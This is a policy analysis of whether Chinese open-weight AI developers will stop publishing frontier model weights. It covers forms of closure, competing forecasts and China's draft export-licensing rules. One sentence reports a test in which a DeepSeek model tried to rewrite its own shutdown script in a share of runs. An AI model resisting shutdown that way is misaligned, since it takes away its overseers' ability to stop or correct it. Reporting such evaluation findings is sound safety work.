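# Scenarios in which the leading open-weight AI developers stop releasing frontier weights

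## What open weights are and what it means to stop releasing them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run, study and modify the model on their own machines without the developer's help or knowledge. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests and get answers back without ever seeing the weights.

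As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models come mostly from a few Chinese companies, and some of these have started to limit what they release. Alibaba launched a flagship model in November without releasing its weights, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). On 3 December, DeepSeek published conditions for opening its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). If the releases stopped, people who build on these models would have to keep using the last published versions, find another supplier or pay for a closed model.

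### Weights, code and data

Developers measure a model's size by counting its weights, also called parameters. Most of the large models named below are mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token, or word fragment, they process. They therefore have two sizes. The total number of weights determines how much memory a machine needs, and the number active for each token determines how much computing that token requires.

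An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights, so an outsider with enough chips could rebuild it. Companies and newspapers often call models open-source when they are only open-weight. The chipmaker Nvidia comes closer than most to the strict sense. It publishes the vast majority of the data behind its Nemotron models, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a newsletter survey of new open models by Brand and Lambert (2026). Other developers partly make up for what they withhold by publishing technical reports. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published one with its Kimi K3 model in July, along with key parts of the infrastructure it had used for training, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Even so, someone who downloads a model's weights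 gets only some of the information needed to train its successor.

Running a model well takes software too. The same weights can be faster and cheaper to run on one combination of chips and code than on another. On 2 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its own users on Huawei's Ascend chips, a release covered in the newspaper report *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026). DeepSeek withheld some components of its full online service, including the software that spreads load across many copies of the model.

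### Download and API

The alternative to a download is an API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model on someone else's servers. The operator of an API can filter requests, set prices, change the model or switch it off. DeepSeek uses both channels, and its new policy requires separate approval for each, so a model cleared for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) also reports that when the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. These guardrails are part of the hosted service, so anyone who runs the downloaded weights has to supply their own.

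Few people can run the largest models at home. GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese), needs at least 217 GB, a hurdle that Cornelißen (2026) calls brutal in *GLM-5.3*. DeepSeek (2026) invited organisations with about 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch about large-scale deployments of its latest model. Many users of open-weight models therefore reach them through an API that a cloud company runs. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, carries GLM-5.3 and shares revenue based on use, according to a headline listed with 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). These users can still move to another host or buy their own hardware, whereas users of a closed model can get it only where its developer sells it.

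### Who releases the strongest models

Meta led at first with its Llama models, and many Chinese laboratories built on them. Then in January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Its ability and efficiency shocked investors, and Nvidia suffered the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, turned to publishing some of its flagships. By the end of that year Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with the rest of the world or passed it, in the judgement of Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). The difference in scale since then is large. In 2026 the biggest open model from a Chinese laboratory in any month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the biggest American one stayed below 130 billion in most months,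 according to Hugging Face figures in China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). (Hugging Face is the American platform on which most developers publish their files.)

The open frontier is the most capable open-weight model at a given date. Five Chinese developers have models at or near it. The table lists each developer's newest flagship as of early December 2026. If that model's weights are unpublished, the table also lists the developer's last open-weight flagship. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

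| Developer | Model | Parameters (active) | Launch | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (8 billion for input, 16 billion for output) | 10 September 2026 | published | MIT |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | August 2026 | published | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion (71 billion) | 16 November 2026 | closed | service only |
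| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (about 104 billion) | October 2026 | published by 5 November | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | – | 14 August 2026 | published 28 August | Z.ai's own |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | – | 23 November 2026 | promised | service only |
| MiniMax | M3.1-Flash-Preview | – | 28 September 2026 | – | – |

DeepSeek's entry, V4.1-Flash, is small for a flagship. DeepSeek (2026) introduced it as the smallest model of a new family but still ranked it above the company's previous flagship, V4-Pro, which had 1.6 trillion parameters according to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). An October update from DeepSeek kept the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. A larger V4.1-Pro is due, though DeepSeek has not announced a date, and it will probably be the first real test of the December policy.

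Alibaba's move looks like less of a reversal given the history of its Max line. Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model whose weights the company published, according to another post on the Korean forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba published those weights in August, then went back to withholding Max weights three months later. It still plans to open smaller Qwen4 models.

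Moonshot, by contrast, put its flagship's weights on Hugging Face, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents it as the company's most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Z.ai may soon have a model of that size too. 东方财富网's *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (2026) reports that GLM-5.5, with three trillion parameters, is expected to launch in December. For now, two of the five companies do not let outsiders download their newest flagship.

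### Five forms of closure

Closure means any step by which a developer stops publishing its best weights. It can be partial, and five forms are worth keeping apart:

- Full closure: the developer offers the model only as a service. Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and publishes no weights.
- Delayed closure: the weights follow the service after a wait. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the files two weeks later.
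- Reduced closure: the developer removes some capability before publishing. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.
- Licensed closure: anyone can download the files, but the terms restrict some uses or charge for them. An organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must go through a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).
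- Regional closure: the developer publishes in some countries and withholds in others. A draft from China's Ministry of Commerce in October would make developers seek approval before they share frontier models abroad.

A single release can combine these forms. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Z.ai reported that the score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. The company later released the weights under a custom licence, which the model card *GLM-5.3* shows in place of MIT.

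Until the weights appear, outsiders cannot tell a delay from a full closure. In its launch post for GLM-5.4, Z.ai promised to open the weights after "necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*) but gave no date. By 5 December, twelve days had passed. GLM-5.3's weights took fourteen days, so the wait is not yet unusual.

Reduced closure is even harder to detect, because nobody outside the developer has the fuller version for comparison. It can happen even when the weights aren't published. Alibaba also removed data aimed at attack skills from the training of Qwen4-Max, then kept that model closed.

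Licensed closure has so far had only mild effects on most users. Z.ai's threshold applies only to very large companies, and its smaller model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, is under the MIT licence. However, Brand and Lambert see licences in general becoming more customised and exclusionary, which is why they consider DeepSeek's MIT releases notable.

The regional example is the weakest of the five because it is only a proposal, and the draft would give open-source technology automatic approval. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about it was overblown, but acknowledged that China could later use the same framework to regulate its AI industry. A ban by a buyer is different because the developer doesn't withhold anything, as when the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement that month.

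### Why nobody can recall a release

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it overnight. On 14 September 2026, DeepSeek began sending every API request for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, so customers could no longer get the old model from DeepSeek. But the company had published V4's weights when it launched the preview version, and it could not withdraw the copies that other people held.

Such copies multiply quickly. The software company Unsloth has posted *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, a version of Z.ai's model converted to a format that runs in common desktop programs on Windows, macOS and Linux. Developers have put 151,448 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face alone. If Alibaba or Z.ai deleted its own pages, that would not remove any of these models. Licence terms come with the files, as Z.ai's do with Unsloth's copy, but in practice they restrain only people who respect them or whom the developer can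 find and sue.

Closure therefore halts the open frontier without lowering it. The best downloadable model stays as good as it was, and only its distance from the closed frontier (the most capable closed model that the public can use) changes.

That distance can be measured in time or in capability, and a halt affects the two differently. The lag is the number of months since the closed frontier first reached the open frontier's current level. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, put it at four months on average in May 2026, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score. If every developer stopped releasing weights when the lag was four months, it would be ten months half a year later, whether or not closed models had improved. The gap in ECI points would grow only by what closed models had gained in that time. If they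 had gained nothing, the gap would still be 8 points, and users of open models would be no further behind in capability.

Other people can go on training a published model, so "halts" is slightly too strong a word. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which the evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked as the top open model in October, reuses the base of an earlier version, and its gains came from much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Xiaomi did this with its own model and a lot of computing power. Someone with similar resources could try it on the last open release from DeepSeek or Moonshot, though nobody knows how much it would improve an ageing base.

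Releasing weights also makes a model's dangerous abilities permanently available. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Z.ai can make its next model harder to misuse, but it can't change the copies of GLM-5.3 that others already have.

### Who depends on them

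Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, the largest share of any country. Alibaba's Qwen family had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026 as of an August count, against about 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Chinese state media reported both sets of figures, but the counts are Hugging Face's own. Downloads are at best a rough guide to use, because one automated system can fetch the same files thousands of times, and a model that fits on a laptop counts as much as one with 2.4 trillion parameters. 东方财富网 reported in November that Chinese models had ranked first in weekly call volume for thirty weeks running, but traffic figures are also limited, because a developer that stopped publishing weights could keep much of its API traffic.

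Some governments are known to depend on open-weight models. AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, chose Qwen as the basis for its latest regional model, and Malaysia announced in 2025 that its sovereign AI ecosystem would run on DeepSeek. American companies rely on these models too. Nvidia, for example, has long used DeepSeek's models in training Nemotron.

A closure would affect some users of open weights more than others. A programmer who adapts a small Qwen model to run on a phone loses little from the closure of Qwen4-Max, provided Alibaba keeps releasing smaller models as it promised. A government that wants near-frontier ability on its own servers, or a company that uses another developer's strongest model to help train its own, would feel the loss when the next generation of models came out.

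## Three views on whether the leading releases will continue

Analysts disagree about what the leading releasers (the developers whose open-weight models set or nearly set the open frontier) will do next. Some expect them to stop releasing weights, because a strong enough model is a security risk, a source of revenue and something a state wants to keep for itself. Others expect the releases to continue, because openness brings Chinese companies users and trust that they could not get otherwise. Several more expect developers to keep weaker or older models open but delay, license or withhold the best ones. Most of these arguments date from April to August 2026, before China's draft export controls, the closing of Qwen4-Max and DeepSeek's new policy, so readers can already check some of them.

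### The case that the leaders will close

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws on its own, and restricted it to a selected group of American organisations. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, thinks Beijing may make the same security judgement once Chinese models come close to Mythos. He told the South China Morning Post that Beijing may find them "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

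Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos on its servers, so it could widen or narrow access afterwards, whereas a developer that publishes weights cannot reverse that decision. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary also published by the Center for a New American Security, adds that nobody has reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities. Some judgements about which models are safe to publish may therefore be wrong, and a dangerous model that is wrongly judged safe spreads worldwide. The commentary predicts that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, but it does not predict that developers will stop releasing weights.

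A government may also want to withhold a model that endangers nobody, because a free download would give rivals the same model. In early July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that included barring public release. Reuters, as quoted in The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, described China's leaders as treating cutting-edge AI as "a critical national asset that needs controls". Analysts on the podcast of the research firm Trivium China saw opportunities for Chinese models shrinking that month, since Washington was considering restrictions too.

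ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gives the bluntest forecast of closure, and its reasons are financial. It appeared in April, just after Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6-Plus only as a hosted service and Z.ai had announced that GLM-5-Turbo would be closed. Chinese developers raise far less than American ones. By ChinaTalk's count, Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk added that the Chinese government had praised open source in policy documents but had not provided money to train models and serve users.

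This forecast looked wrong for several months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and Alibaba released those of Qwen3.8-Max in August. Qwen4-Max fitted the forecast in November, but so far only one of the five leading companies has firmly closed its newest flagship. DeepSeek, at least, also has more money than it did in April, having raised 50 billion yuan in May in its first outside funding round. Its investors will eventually want a return, so the round may have only postponed the financial pressure.

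### The case that releases will continue

Z.ai kept the weights of its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, the company's director of product, said in a 2025 interview that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind because it showed that a company could become famous by giving its model away and still earn money through its API. Li said a company has to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". Li also thought that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API". *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, quotes the interview and gives the fullest account of why openness suits both the companies and the state.

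Customers can run open weights on their own machines, so they don't have to trust a Chinese company with their data. Price matters too, and companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 came out, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Releasing weights also helps a company that is short of chips. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a start-up with few chips struggles to serve its users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can do much of the serving on their own hardware. The start-up gives up some revenue but gets attention that helps it attract investors and talent.

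Labs also have a research reason to keep releasing. The newsletter AI Proem's *Part 1*, on DeepSeek's V4, calls open source "an R&D efficiency mechanism" for Chinese labs that lack computing power. When one lab publishes a method that works, the others can adopt it without using their own computing power to rediscover it. Luong (2026) describes a similar loop among users in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Wide adoption leads outsiders to adapt and improve the models, and better models attract more users.

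For the Chinese government, Cheung and Wang find three further benefits:

- Chips. Nvidia's chips are hard to replace partly because so much AI software runs on CUDA, its programming platform. When a developer publishes weights, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware and software to the model directly.
- Standards. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in China, argues that countries which adopt Chinese open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" attached to them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules".
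- Sovereignty. The owner of a foreign closed model can see its users' data and cut them off. A domestic closed model keeps the data in China, but its owner can still withdraw it. Only possession of the weights lets a ministry, bank or army run a model entirely offline and adapt it to classified data.

According to The Strategist's summary, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks open source has too many advantages for the Communist Party to drop it.

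The developers have made soft commitments to keep releasing weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company was likely to keep its most advanced models open and that openness was compatible with making money, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, DeepSeek's long-term aim.) DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in its December policy. Its reasons were research, economic innovation, outside inspection and less dependence on any single provider, according to the news site Guancha, citing copies of the document.

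A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models adds little to the danger to China itself. The engineer said that few people have the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten the country, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) makes the same argument about criminals. Running a 2.8-trillion-parameter model for thousands of users does take that much computing power, but an attacker may need much less, as GLM-5.3's cheap Firefox exploits suggest.

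Most of the government's reasons also don't require a company to publish its best model. Huawei could tune its chips to weights it received under contract. A bank could run a model offline under a private licence. Labs could keep describing their methods in technical reports without publishing weights. The commercial reasons depend much more on public release, since foreign customers won't trust or build on a model they cannot get. But the previous flagship may be good enough to attract them. Cheung and Wang's case for openness is therefore strongest against a complete stop, and they expect Beijing to move towards tiers, with security review for frontier models and the most sensitive ones confined to domestic use.

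### Why one open rival makes closing costly

Competition could keep a company open even if it would rather close. Once a model's weights are public, any cloud company can sell access to it (if the licence allows), and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. If two developers have models of about the same quality and one of them closes, its customers can switch to the other developer's open model at that low price. The developer that closed would gain little, because it could charge extra only for whatever its own model does better, and it would lose publicity and the outside developers who build on its work.

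DeepSeek's price cuts show how strong this pressure can be. After launching V4 in the spring, it offered developers a 75% discount on V4-Pro and cut the price of cached input (text the system has already processed) to a tenth of its earlier level across its API. AI Proem expected this to put pressure on Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and anyone else trying to charge premium prices. Companies further behind have even more reason to release their weights because, as ChinaTalk observes, an open model gets attention more easily than a closed one that nobody wants to pay for.

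The argument fails in at least four situations. First, a closed model may be so much better than the best open one that customers pay for it anyway. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* put the output price of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 about 70% below that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic still had plenty of buyers. Second, a company may earn its money elsewhere, as a cloud provider does when its model brings in clients for its other services. Third, a government order could apply to all the open developers at once, so none would lose customers to another. Fourth, the open rivals may disappear. Liang told investors that China has too many companies building foundation models and will end up with three or four in real competition, according to an unconfirmed recording translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*.

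Qwen4-Max is the best test so far. Alibaba kept its weights closed even though Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, a strong open rival, less than two weeks earlier. Alibaba also had no commanding lead, as Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 on the rest, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. Alibaba did cut its API prices from those of Qwen3.8-Max, by 25% for input and 70% for cached input, though part of the cut probably reflects a design that is cheaper to run. Still, competition seems to have affected Alibaba's prices more than its decision about the weights.

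Each closure makes it easier for the remaining companies to close, because their users have fewer open alternatives. A company that closes when there are five strong open developers leaves its users four alternatives, but if only Moonshot and DeepSeek remained open, either could close and leave its users just one. Competition could therefore keep companies releasing weights for a long time and then stop doing so quite suddenly.

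### The case for partial closure

In a speech to the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi Jinping called the present a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open source, The Wire China reported. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, calls the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Many commentators took it as a promise that Chinese models would stay open.

Webster, who edits the DigiChina project at Stanford, disagrees. Xi's next main point was the need for security and controllability, and he closed the speech by calling for guarding against loss of control. This was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The slogan Xi used, "open source and openness", goes back to a 2017 plan written before large language models existed, and The Strategist notes that Xinhua applied it to AI chip design this March. Beijing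 could follow it without releasing any frontier models. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

Webster notes that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but didn't, so officials evidently found the risk acceptable. He then considers what might change their minds.

He thinks political dissent is an unlikely trigger. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to pass identity checks and use closely watched platforms, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware. Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger, but a new model changes the danger only if some attacker has the skill, the computers and the motive to hurt China and is held back by the models already available. A laboratory demonstration that a model could help design a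 pathogen might also alarm leaders. They could still let the releases continue and have developers remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Chinese officials also have time because China trails the United States. Webster cites a Silicon Valley consensus that the gap is roughly six months, so American companies will probably encounter a new danger first. Beijing could then block the next Chinese release or require a specific fix. All of this suggests that control will be selective. He also warns that the question may reflect the assumptions of the people asking it. American scholars spent years asking when a richer China would become democratic, and waiting for a crackdown on open models may be a similar mistake.

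The companies are also divided internally. Technicians from Moonshot told The Strategist in May that their research team favoured open source, while the marketing team wanted closed models because they bring in more revenue. Chinese media described a similar dispute at Alibaba in January, according to Cheung and Wang. Alibaba then sold the strongest Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models only as services before it published Qwen3.8-Max. Webster thinks the Qwen3.6 decision was most likely commercial, because Alibaba has a huge cloud business and can serve many more users itself than a start-up can. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in the People's Daily in 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs".

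The Strategist forecasts "a bit of both", and the Taipei Times commentary also expects hybrid releases. In July, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised software companies to prepare for this by keeping a backup supplier and no longer assuming that every new model will arrive "globally, immediately, with downloadable weights". What Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot have done since supports that advice.

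Partial closure is the safest of the forecasts, partly because it is too broad and covers almost every outcome. It would be true if Alibaba kept one model back while Moonshot published a slightly better one, or if every company published only year-old models. A government that wants near-frontier ability on its own servers would barely notice the first outcome but would suffer badly from the second. Such users mainly need at least one leading developer to keep publishing its best model soon after launch, as Moonshot did in the autumn.

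### Where the views part

The three views differ most on government orders, because these could stop every Chinese developer at once. Beijing has so far supported open releases without requiring them. In a statement, the chair of the Shanghai conference asked governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property, which leaves companies free to stop releasing weights. Stanford HAI warned in 2025 that there was "no guarantee" state support would continue. Washington could also act against a company that wants to keep releasing weights. After a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (training its model on the outputs of American ones), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions "will be on the table", according to Lawfare.

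The dispute over revenue and reach depends on the kind of company. Alibaba can sell a closed model together with its other cloud services. DeepSeek has no cloud business, but according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that its largest source of revenue is business customers, even though they can download its models for free. If that revenue is enough to sustain DeepSeek, it will be harder to argue that start-ups have to stop releasing weights for financial reasons. Moonshot and Z.ai are less predictable because they also have to pay for much larger training runs.

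Witzke and Webster differ on what it would take for Beijing to restrict releases. Witzke thinks dangerous capability might be enough. Webster expects officials to wait until the risks that remain after mitigation outweigh the benefits, though he accepts that a major incident could end the most advanced releases without ending all of them.

Safety thresholds could lead a developer to stop releasing frontier weights even without an order or an incident. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek's policy requires an internal ethics committee to approve the release of any model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model in a risk area such as cyberattacks. It is unknown whether this review would block any releases. 刘 doubts that voluntary promises will hold when they conflict with commercial interests. A company could approve a risky model to win users, or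 cite safety as a reason to withhold a model it wants to sell exclusively. On 4 December, a day after the policy was published, Guancha found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website.

If today's leaders stop releasing weights, it will matter less if other developers can take their place. ChinaTalk expected companies below the Chinese frontier to keep releasing models to get attention, and thought distillation would let them build a passable model cheaply. But Liang forecast that only three or four competitors would survive, which would leave fewer developers to take over. If both are right, open models would still appear, but from fewer and weaker developers, and they would fall further behind closed models.

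## Whether the Chinese government will stop or license releases

The Chinese government's formal proposal so far is much milder than a ban on releasing weights. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would require export licences for some AI technology, but would grant them automatically when a developer releases that technology as open source. Until the final rules take effect, developers must register before they export anything on the draft list. This arrangement allows releases for now, but the government could easily use it to stop them.

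### From a court roundtable to a draft rule

In May 2026 the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court convened a roundtable at which scholars discussed how to regulate open models. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control, which Cheung and Wang describe:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would go through a filing process with the regulator.
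- Developers of strategic and frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or developers would open it only in a limited way under strict control.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, based on what the models can do. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read broadly, the condition on vulnerabilities would have covered GLM-5.3.

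These scholars don't make policy, but MOFCOM was working on the same problem. Its talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which Reuters reported in early July, also covered the companies' unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Cheung and Wang add that officials at the meetings raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. On 21 July the Financial Times reported that regulators were consulting AI and chip companies about tighter export controls, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

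Between those two reports, Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai that included a call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", as Webster quotes it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that day that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as Kimi K3. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early, so the consultations evidently were not an order to wait.

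The October draft is intended to serve both of Xi's aims. MOFCOM's spokesperson said, in almost the same words Xi had used, that the AI entries were meant to keep the technology secure and controllable and to encourage open source and sharing. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) also reports a promise that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded at the Shanghai conference, would get easier access to the technology they need for joint projects and training. If Beijing later tightened the general rule, that promise could become the basis for a regional closure, in which members could get technology that other countries could not.

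### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a government licence to export restricted ones. They can export unlisted technologies freely but must register the contract. The Ministry of Commerce set out these categories in *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025), when it last revised the catalogue.

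The new draft, Announcement No. 48, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Of the 40 technologies, 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted.

Several of the prohibited AI entries are specialised, including large models trained on China's "core data" and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or sensitive government work, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). These are unlikely to affect a company that trains a general model on public text. But the prohibited list also includes technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery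 of vulnerabilities. A strong coding model can do some of both. If officials applied these entries to general models as well as purpose-built hacking tools, they could cover most frontier open-weight models. The spokesperson said that the scope was precise and limited and that the great majority of AI technology could still be exported freely.

How foreign users get a restricted model makes a large difference. The table is based on the announcement and the spokesperson's answers.

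| How foreign users get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | no export control |
| Lightweight version running on the user's device | no export control |
| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | export; automatic licence possible |
| Other local deployment abroad | export; licence needed |
| New open-source release | export; automatic licence |
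| Technology already in the public domain | no export control |

The spokesperson said automatic licensing would basically allow a company to export as soon as it had filed. This makes the draft much less strict than Chen's middle tier, which would require a frontier model to pass a security assessment before release.

Even so, the rules slightly favour closed models. A company needs no export licence to sell API access to a model whose weights stay in China, but publishing the weights requires paperwork and depends on approval remaining automatic. This advantage probably had little to do with Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba launched the model the day after the public comment period on the draft ended, but it had withheld the weights of earlier Max models well before the draft existed.

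### Whether posting weights counts as an export

The ministries treat the first open release of a restricted model as an export. The spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the kinds of "technology export" that would get automatic licences. In general, restricted technology counts as exported when it moves from inside China to outside it, so weights on a public site such as Hugging Face are exported as soon as someone abroad can download them.

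MiniMax has acted on the same reading. It told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the export registration required to open-source some of its models and license them abroad (Yicai, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026).

Once the weights are public, the public-domain exclusion applies, so a Chinese cloud company could install the model for a customer in Malaysia without an export licence for the weights. The exclusion does not cover the first release, because the technology is not yet in the public domain.

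The spokesperson did not address what happens if a developer posts its weights only on a Chinese platform, such as AtomGit, though the technology would still cross the border whenever someone abroad downloaded it. The spokesperson also did not say how much a company has to change a published model before the result counts as new technology. That matters for models such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro that are built on an earlier release.

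The draft also covers methods for training large models, according to Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). A detailed technical report could therefore be subject to licensing, as the weights could. Automatic licensing would apply to open-source AI technology generally, so a release containing both weights and a report would probably be allowed under the present draft. If Beijing tightened the rule, developers might omit the methods before they stopped publishing weights.

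### The registration duty already in force

The ministries imposed the first obligation before the comment period ended. Since 16 October, anyone who exports a technology on the draft list has had to register beforehand on a MOFCOM website. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way on that date, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

Four situations trigger the duty: a transfer of ownership abroad, a licence for foreign use of technology held in China, a change to a foreign owner or controlling party, and any other case that MOFCOM specifies. An open-weight release best fits the second situation, because the developer gives people abroad permission to use the model. The fourth lets the ministry extend the duty by issuing a notice.

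Registration is a smaller burden than licensing. The exporter gives its own details and the recipient's, along with the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. The form suits a contract between two companies better than a public download, where the developer cannot know who the recipients will be. MOFCOM said it wanted to learn how much demand these exports had and to prevent possible risks. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

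DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered within a week. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced the registrations as an answer to people who asked whether China was turning against openness (Yicai, *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用*, 2026). The account also said that companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). MiniMax's registration covers models it expects to release as well as recent ones, so the company does not have to finish each model before registering it.

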